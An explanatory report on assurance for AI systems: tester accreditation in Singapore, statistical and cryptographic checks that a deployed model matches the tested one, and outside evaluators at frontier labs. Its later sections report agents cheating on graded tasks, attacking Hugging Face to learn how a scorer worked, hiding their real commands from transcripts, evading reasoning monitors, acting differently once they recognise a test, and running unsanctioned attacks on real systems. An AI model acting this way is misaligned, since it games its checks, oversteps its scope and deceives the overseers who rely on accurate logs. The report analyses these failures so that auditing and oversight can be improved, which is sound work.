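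IMDA and the foundation launched the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on the same day. Until then, deployers had little way to tell a competent tester from a poor one. Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, said in The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) that many testers may simply run public benchmarks or generic jailbreaks against a client's system. Lianhe Zaobao's *我国推AI代理测试指南助企业识别风险 五家测试公司获认证* listed the first five accredited firms as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had been testers in the pilot. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reported that CREST, an international cybersecurity non-profit, opened a separate accreditation in August for firms that test the security of generative AI.

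Accreditation in Singapore lasts 12 months and covers only the kinds of testing that a firm has shown it can do. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, a page written before the programme launched, says that the foundation will check a firm's technical competence against guidelines such as the starter kit. The foundation will also check the firm's track record, finances, capacity and declared business scope, and it expects a commitment to do business in Singapore. None of the listed criteria concerns a tester's independence from its clients.

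The foundation charges no fees, so it does not earn more by accrediting more firms. But it wants the testing market to grow and may introduce accredited firms to customers, which gives it some reason to be lenient when accrediting them. It warns that accreditation does not guarantee that any system a firm has tested is safe, and that an assessment does not cover later changes. A bank that hires one of the five firms should therefore check that the accreditation covers the risk it cares about, and agree before testing starts whether customers will see the results.

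## Checking that the deployed model is the one that was tested

Suppose one of Singapore's accredited firms tests the bank's chatbot in March and finds few faults. Its report covers one version of the chatbot in one configuration. By June, any of these could be different:

- **Weights.** The provider has put a newer, smaller or further trained model behind the same name.
- **Numerical precision.** The provider now stores the weights as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. This is called quantisation, and it saves memory and money.
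- **System prompt.** Bank staff have added a paragraph about a new savings account, or the provider has added hidden instructions of its own.
- **Filters.** The firewall vendor has updated its detector, or an administrator has raised a threshold.
- **Retrieved data.** The document index has new pages in it.
- **Tools.** The chatbot can now issue refunds as well as send email.
- **Provider.** The bank buys access through a reseller, which has started sending requests to a different company.

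The bank can log the changes its own staff make, but it may never hear about changes the model's provider makes. *VeriLLM* (2025) lists lower precision, pruned weights and altered prompts among the common practices that users are not told about. Some changes have innocent reasons. For example, a provider may move requests to a less busy version of a model at peak times. But a provider can also profit by charging for an expensive model while running a cheaper one.

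### Comparing two sets of answers

Asking a deployed model what it is does not confirm that it is the model that was tested. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that a one-line system prompt usually made models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba identify themselves as Meta's Llama. Even without that prompt, the models' answers included only their family name and developer, not their size or precision.

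An outsider can instead compare the served model's answers with reference answers. These can come from the tester's own copy of the model if the weights are public, or otherwise from the same service on the day of the original test. Models choose their words partly at random, so identical models will give different answers to the same question, and the tester has to compare many answers from each source.

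*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this check as a two-sample test. The tester assumes that replies from the tested model and the deployed model come from the same distribution, and rejects that assumption if the two sets of replies differ by more than chance would normally produce.

The simplest case is a question with a yes or no answer. Suppose that the reference says yes 60% of the time and the served model 50%. The number of replies needed from each is roughly:

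*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

Here *p* and *q* are the two yes rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to 80% power, the chance of detecting a real difference. With yes rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the answer is about 385. The bank would still miss the difference one time in five. If it ran the test every week on an honest provider, it should expect two or three false alarms a year.

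Most replies are longer than one word, so Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how similar two texts are, called a kernel. They got the best results with a simple one, the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. The test combines the average similarities into a distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = similarity within the reference sample + similarity within the served sample − 2 × similarity between the samples

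In the yes or no example, two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Two reference answers match 52% of the time, two served answers match 50% of the time, and a reference answer matches a served answer 50% of the time, so the distance is 0.52 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02. It would be zero if the two models said yes equally often. To check whether an observed distance could be due to chance, the tester can pool all the replies, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance. If fewer than 5% of these distances are at least as large as the original, the tester rejects the idea that the models are the same.

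Gao and colleagues tried this test on open models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten replies per prompt. The test's median power was 77.4% against versions with lower precision or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It had much less power to tell 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It caught every swap between model families, but only about three quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

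They then tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which nine providers served four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. So many failures are unlikely to be due to chance, because the researchers set the false alarm rate at 1% and failed an endpoint only if the test rejected it in at least five of ten repeats.

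The 11 endpoints may have failed without running a cheaper model, since a provider that handled a sampling setting wrongly would also fail. Such an error could explain why Perplexity's replies varied less than the reference's. The failing endpoints' answers were not necessarily worse, because the distance correlated only moderately with differences in accuracy on programming tasks. Only two of the nine providers disclosed any optimisation that alters a model's answers. One was Together AI, which Liang co-founded and whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication. The code and a set of one million replies are public, so others can check the method.

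### Small changes, mixed traffic and recognised questions

Quantisation is hard to detect from a model's text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell four models from their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same approach had been about 98% accurate at telling entirely different models apart. Benchmark scores were little help either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

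Cai and colleagues also ran the Hamming test on smaller Llama models. Its power to detect 8-bit versions stayed below 20%, but Gao and colleagues had rated it as strong against 8-bit versions in a similar set-up. Because results vary this much, a tester should measure the test's power on its own model and prompts before treating a pass as evidence that the deployed model is the one that was tested.

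Behaviour on rare inputs can change even when average answers stay almost the same, so a change too small to detect in the averages may still matter to a bank. Some averages change too. At 8-bit precision, the smaller Llama 3 8B's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 20.4% to 15.2%. If the March report was about resistance to attacks, the comparison should include some of those attacks, since ordinary questions may not reveal a change in refusals.

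A provider could also send only some of the traffic to the cheaper model. The table continues the yes-or-no example, in which the cheaper model outputs yes 50% of the time and the real model 60%.

| Requests sent to the substitute | Overall yes rate | Replies needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 385 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,531 |
| 20% | 58% | 9,490 |
| 10% | 59% | 37,824 |

If a substituted model answers a tenth as often, a test needs about a hundred times as many replies to detect it. Cai and colleagues saw the same effect with the Hamming test, which did no better than chance when one reply in five came from an 8-bit model.

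Newer methods address this problem. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the share of requests that a gateway diverts to another model, but only if the auditor has already added that model to its library of candidates. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual replies that would be very unlikely from the claimed model, instead of comparing averages. It first corrects for shifts that affect all replies, such as a different temperature setting, which controls how random a model's choices are.

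The third difficulty is that a provider may recognise the auditor's questions. It could match incoming prompts against known benchmarks and send only the matches to the real model. Models can also recognise tests themselves, which is a separate problem. To avoid detection by the provider, the auditor can use new questions that resemble normal use and spread them over time and across accounts. The bank is well placed to do this because its customers' real questions are ordinary traffic.

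Token probabilities give a tester much more information than text alone. Some providers return them with each reply, and Cai and colleagues consider comparing them the strongest of the software methods. But the tester needs its own copy of the model's weights, and the provider can stop returning the probabilities. In March 2025, Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock service did not offer them. Exact comparison also fails for honest providers, because their hardware and software differ from the tester's. On 100 questions, with randomness switched off, no service's output exactly matched what Cai and colleagues got from the same models on their own machines.

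Tests for wholesale substitution have become very good. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the limits of their knowledge, detected all 155 substitutions in its main experiment and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. With so few controls, however, the result is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 17%. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies models by the tools they choose in set situations, and distinguished all 630 pairs of models in its test. Small changes to the prompt rarely affected those choices.

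That stability helps identify the model, but it also means the test may miss changes that matter to the bank. *API-TAIL* similarly treats different default system prompts as legitimate, because its purpose is to catch substitution without accusing honest providers. If someone rewrote the system prompt in May, a good identity test should still pass the chatbot, even though the March report no longer describes it. The bank therefore also needs to compare the answers of the whole chatbot with those from March.

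### Attestation and audits inside secure hardware

Sampling needs no help from the provider. With the provider's cooperation, the bank can get stronger evidence.

One option is to run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that keeps its contents hidden from the rest of the machine. The hardware computes a hash of the software inside, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. It then signs the hash with a key that nobody can extract from the chip, producing a signed statement called an attestation. If the attestation includes a hash of the weights that matches the one the tester recorded in March, the bank knows that the weights are the same.

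Cai and colleagues measured how much the secure mode slows an eight-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA H100 processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced total output by about 3% and increased the wait for the first word of each reply by 16%. Larger models that need several processors could slow down more. Persuading providers to offer attestation and publish the hashes is a greater obstacle than the slowdown. Customers also have to trust the chip maker, and researchers have found several ways to attack this kind of hardware.

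A hash identifies a model but gives no information about how well it did in a test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed joining the two:

1. The tester encrypts its test code and questions, and the provider encrypts its model. Both check the attestation of a secure environment and then send their files to it.
2. The environment runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, code and questions to the score. The statement goes into a public log.
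3. When the service later answers customers, another secure environment checks the model's hash against the log and refuses to run a different model. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the score.

The weights stay hidden from the tester and the questions from the provider, which would also help benchmark makers such as Waibl and colleagues keep their prompts private.

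The prototype was expensive because it ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor outside the secure environment. Schnabl and colleagues attribute a 2.2-fold overhead to the secure environment and a 21.7-fold overhead to the ordinary processors. Multiplied together, these raised the cost about 48-fold, from $0.12 to $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The researchers expect about a fivefold overhead with secure graphics processors.

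Lack of memory also forced them to test a 4-bit version of the model. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, while the 16-bit version on the graphics processor scored 58.9%, but the two runs also differed in other settings. The proposal allows a provider to have a compressed version audited and then serve the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed version was made from the full one. That statement does not establish that the two behave alike, so the bank should insist on a test of the version its customers will use.

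### Cryptographic proofs of inference

With a cryptographic proof, the bank does not have to trust the chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. After the model replies, the provider can compute a proof that those weights produced the reply from the prompt. Anyone can check the proof without the weights, and a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about them.

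Until recently, these proofs took many orders of magnitude more computing than generating the reply, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*. Two systems published in November 2026 reduced this to less than a hundred times the computing needed for the reply. One is FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and presented in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The other is presented in Solberg's *Sable* (2026). The FlashProve figures below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

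| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters (17 billion active per token) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Length of request | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Computing, relative to running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one core |
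| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

The two overheads are not directly comparable because FlashProve's is measured against widely used serving software and Sable's against Solberg's own. Solberg recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public, because its proofs gradually reveal the weights.

Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. That is too expensive for every chatbot message, but the bank could ask for proofs of a random sample of past replies. If the provider had sent 20% of requests to a cheaper model, the chance that 30 randomly chosen replies would include at least one the provider could not prove is 1 − 0.8³⁰, or about 99.9%. The 30 proofs would cost about $2. The sampling test in the earlier example needed 9,490 replies from each model and would still have missed the substitution one time in five.

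The main difficulty is that providers do not normally run their models in a form that these systems can prove. Ordinary inference uses rounded decimal arithmetic, and the rounding varies with the hardware and with how many requests the machine is handling. FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Sable's version agrees with the original on the most likely next token only 86.3% of the time. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the first choice of FlashProve's version at every token. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version or use a looser check. If it served the whole-number version, the bank would need a test report on that too.

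Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid this by proving ordinary inference, including any hidden prompt and the amount of reasoning the provider allowed. This would cover more of what can change without notice. However, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, and part of the argument that the method keeps secret information hidden is unfinished.

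It is also easy to read too much into a proof. FlashProve can check every token of a reply, but its main benchmark checked only one per request, and the customer has to make sure that every token was checked. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that it does not check the random choice of words and that a reply cut short would pass as a complete one. The customer also has to get the commitment from someone other than the provider, such as the firm that tested the model. Anthropic has formally proved that the protocol is secure, but it does not promise that the working code matches the protocol. According to Ticong, Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

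Faster proofs are available to users who accept less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an older system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with seven billion parameters. The paper's own method checks only a sample of the calculation, so the provider can commit to the whole run in about six milliseconds and the customer can check the sample in 12 milliseconds. The check might miss cheating in a small part of the calculation, and each check reveals some of the model's weights.

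Attestations and proofs can show which model ran, but not whether it is safe. If a prompt could make the tested model reveal another customer's balance, it could do the same to the deployed model, and the proof would still be valid. Attestations and proofs also cover only the computation their designers specified. A proof about the weights, the prompt and the reply would not cover the bank's firewall, its document search or what the email tool did afterwards.

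### What a test report should record

Cai and colleagues ask providers to disclose exact model versions, including numerical precision. Schnabl and colleagues' signed statements would tie a score to the model, the test code and the questions. The bank's chatbot has other parts that these statements don't cover, and a useful report would identify each part and explain which changes would invalidate which results.

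| Part | What to record | What voids the results |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact version, precision, and a hash or commitment if there is one | Any change voids the whole report |
| Instructions and settings | Full system prompt, temperature and reasoning limit | A new task or a removed restriction voids the whole report; a small edit requires a short retest |
| Filters | Firewall version, rules and thresholds | A change voids the detection and false positive rates |
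| Documents | Date of the index, its sources and access permissions | A new source or changed permissions void the results on leaks and indirect injection |
| Tools | Name, version and permissions of each | A new tool or wider permissions void the results on tool use |
| Tests | Dates, test code, questions, number of attempts and how the tester judged the replies | The expiry date passes |

Under a stricter rule, where any change voids the whole report, the report would lapse as soon as someone corrected a fee in a document, and staff would soon ignore the rule. ETSI's standard has a looser rule, which recommends new tests after a major update but leaves the developer to decide what counts as major. Listing the changes in advance takes that decision away from the developer, who would have to pay for the retest. The table still relies on judgement about what counts as a small edit, and one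 sentence added to a system prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, so the short retest should include the attacks that came closest to succeeding.

An expiry date is necessary because the bank will not notice every change. The bank's contract should also require the provider to give notice before changing the weights or precision, though the bank would still need sampling, attestation or proofs to check whether the provider had complied.

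Finally, the tester should save several hundred replies to a fixed set of private questions on the day of the test, along with the settings used. If the model's weights are not public, these replies are the only reference for a later comparison, and nobody can collect them after the provider withdraws the old version.

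## Outside evaluators at frontier AI laboratories

A bank that rents its model can record which version it tested, but it usually can't examine how the developer trained the model or what the model does without its filters. A few outside organisations get some of this access, including METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do; Apollo Research, which tested Anthropic's auto mode; and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Most of what the bank can learn about a frontier model beyond the developer's own claims comes from these evaluators, and their findings depend heavily on what the developer lets them see.

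### What each kind of access shows

| Access | What an evaluator can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How the product responds to a given input | Whether the model or a filter stopped an attack |
| Safeguards switched off | What the model itself can do | How the product behaves with its filters on |
| Reasoning and logs | How the model reached a result, and whether it cheated | Whether the reasoning and logs are complete and honest |
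| Weights | Whether further training or a look at the model's internals reveals hidden abilities | How the developer's staff use and monitor the model |
| Internal documents and staff | Whether the company's safety argument holds up and what in training caused a fault | Anything the company leaves out |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it gives them concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, which may work differently in practice from how documents describe it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more. An evaluator with the model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful reply more likely, while a black-box tester has to guess. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model to find out whether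 it has lost a dangerous ability or only learned to refuse.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how thorough an audit was. They range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper is the founding framework of AVERI, an institute launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the paper had 47 co-authors and argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. A high level would not show that the audit's findings were favorable, so a buyer needs to see the findings too.

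Developers have reasons to restrict access. Each additional person with access to the weights increases the risk of theft or tampering, and an evaluator may later work for a competitor. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

But a trade secret may also be evidence about risk. If a training method rewarded a model for deceiving its users, an evaluator would want to publish the method and the developer would want to keep it secret. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

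Evaluators have secrets too, such as their test questions. MINT Lab describes a pilot in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The kind of secure hardware that Schnabl and colleagues used could protect both the lab's secrets and the evaluator's.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR expresses it as the time a skilled person would need for the same task. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and gave three values:

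| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

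None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure can make the model look too weak, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would still count as success under all three treatments.

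METR considered none of the three numbers robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below the highest danger level in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had measured and supplied. The conclusion may well be correct, but it is not fully independent of the company.

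OpenAI had given METR the finished model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual restrictions) and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. A tester who saw only the final scores could have reported the 270 hours as a true measure of the model's ability. UK AISI, the British institute, reported in July that it had also found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

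METR carried out the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Few of the commercial test reports described earlier disclose as much about what the client could have suppressed.

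### Testing a model without its filters

On 28 September, UK AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than OpenAI's previous models. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version did this in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the simulated victims were outside the scope of the task.

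OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity, were off during this test, so the result applies to the model and not to the product OpenAI sells. A bank can't conclude from it that its Astra-based agent would attack someone in three runs out of ten. To estimate the risk from the product, UK AISI would have to repeat the scenarios with the classifiers on, ideally using tasks that resemble the bank's.

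Testing with the filters off still shows how much damage the model could do if somebody disabled or evaded them. It also makes the two models easier to compare, because differences in their filters can't affect the result.

The ranking of the two models also depends on the scenario. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports another simulation from OpenAI's documentation, in which monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol. Astra looks safer than Sol in this simulation but more dangerous in UK AISI's. Both results can be right, since one scenario may elicit behavior that the other does not. Astra's rate was still about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks, so a company running 100,000 similar tasks a month could expect about 60. The flagged cases included changing a script to get around a production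 safeguard.

### What the agents' records added

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

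The evaluators had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an unauthorized message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

An outsider with only Hugging Face's records could have established that an attack took place, but the agents' own records showed why. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a fault in the test, and they were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Removing the impossible tasks might therefore have removed the motive, which better protection for the answers would not have done.

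Some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway. This suggests that testers can't rely on instructions alone to keep an agent within bounds.

Agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such substitutions, all on a small scale. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security. Otherwise, an auditor who assumes that logs are accurate will miss the cases in which an agent has concealed what it did.

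Time and volume also limited the work. OpenAI first planned two days on its premises, then invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all. On the last visit, they learned that they had misunderstood a term used throughout the messages. They had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, and should establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would fix it. The August investigation did not cover remedies and examined only one incident. California's attorney general says in a lawsuit that OpenAI had 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

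Evaluators can learn other things from documents and staff. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and lack of detail in its questions, and argued that such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers. Prompting the model would not have exposed this weakness, because it was in the company's reasoning. METR staff have also spent three weeks at a time attacking the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI, and found new vulnerabilities in both.

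### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness occurs when a model detects that it is being tested. If the model behaves better as a result, the test will underestimate how often it misbehaves in use.

Apollo Research and OpenAI measured the effect in 2025, in the work on scheming that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that matters to a task. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' chains of thought often included remarks that the situation looked like a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. They therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models getting better at spotting tests.

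A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model recognises a share *a* of tests and always behaves well in those, and that it misbehaves at a rate *m* whenever it believes the situation is real. The test will then measure a rate *r* = (1 − *a*)*m*, so the rate in use is:

*m* = *r* / (1 − *a*)

| Tests the model recognises | Rate in use if the test finds 0.4% |
|---|---|
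| 0% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 40% |

A perfect score is also weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. After 1,000 independent tests with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3% at 95% confidence. If the model recognised 90% of the tests, only the other 100 would be informative, and the limit would rise to about 3%.

Nobody knows *a* precisely. Evaluators can count how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning, but the model might recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. A low count of mentions is therefore weak evidence that the model has not recognised the tests.

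Recent models do notice when they are being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", meaning the model's reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish reliability across settings.

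Test environments often contain clues that they are tests. UK AISI ran an open-source agent, OpenClaw, inside a sealed environment and took some precautions. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also detect worse behavior. A later model with a cleaner record might worry METR more, since training could have taught it to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-release test can't determine whether such a model misbehaves less or has learned to avoid detection, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

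Awareness can also make behaviour worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sought information about a scorer because they were aware that it would judge them. Evaluators therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that the real rate of bad behaviour is always higher than the measured rate. It is better to compare test results with records of ordinary use, which again requires access to logs.

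### Tests that reached real systems

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the misconfigured tests dated back to April. The test environments were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations for several weeks and had resumed them with new controls by 31 August. METR also began investigating the incidents.

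UK AISI had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July. In its technical paper, which Willison quotes, the institute reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two cyber challenges. Some were aimed at real people and organisations. None succeeded, and the institute knows of no harm. The most serious case involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI says in its own published account that two of the 19 involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models.

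The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers to measure what a capable attacker could do with the models. This made the test more realistic but also more dangerous. The danger is growing as models become more capable, because a test environment that contained last year's model may not contain a newer one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular's account of its own tests, reports that Astra solved 63% of one set of easy hacking challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

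Anyone who tests a capable agent should be able to guarantee four things.

The first is isolation. Before every run, the tester should confirm from inside the environment that the agent cannot reach anything real. According to SecurityBrief UK, UK AISI is tightening internet access and redesigning its tests so that containment does not depend on whether a model tests its limits. If a task needs the internet, the tester can simulate the relevant part, though this makes the test less realistic.

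Next, the tester has to define the scope. OpenAI says that UK AISI's prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. No list of forbidden systems can cover the whole internet, so a tester should forbid everything it has not expressly permitted. Technical controls have to enforce this rule, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack knew they were out of scope and continued.

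The tester also has to watch the agent while it works. UK AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, but the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July. The institute is adding monitoring that can flag or stop out-of-scope actions as they happen. OpenAI introduced monitors for all uses of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation, and restricted network access in its tests.

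Finally, the tester must promptly tell anyone the agent may have affected. UK AISI worked with GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove what the agent had left there and to notify users. Victims can't check their systems for damage from an incident they don't know about. In Anthropic's case, at least three months passed between the earliest tests and the public disclosure. A bank that hires a firm to attack its chatbot with AI agents should put all four guarantees in the contract, with a deadline in hours for notification.

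### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. On 29 September, both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, committing to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

Reuters reported that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports. OpenAI also dismissed three employees that month, telling CNBC that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe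 they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff were embedded at the company. On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms of these arrangements vary a lot. The table draws on Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and published accounts of Apollo Research's agreement.

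| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems; approved employees | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts |
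| Main exclusions | Customer data, exchanges with lawyers, and usually model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or trade-secret reasons | Anything further that OpenAI declines to share |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand; no veto | Redactions of confidential information; OpenAI must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently | Redactions of non-public information; no results about internal-only models |

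On these terms, Anthropic has come close to its pledge with METR, while OpenAI has not. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

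Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve the assessors' staff and choose which employees they meet. Screening staff for security and conflicts of interest is reasonable when outsiders will see unreleased models. Choosing the interviewees is harder to defend, because evaluators most need to hear from employees who are critical of the company. Apollo Research can ask to speak to other employees, and it can report publicly if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, so that readers at least know something is missing.

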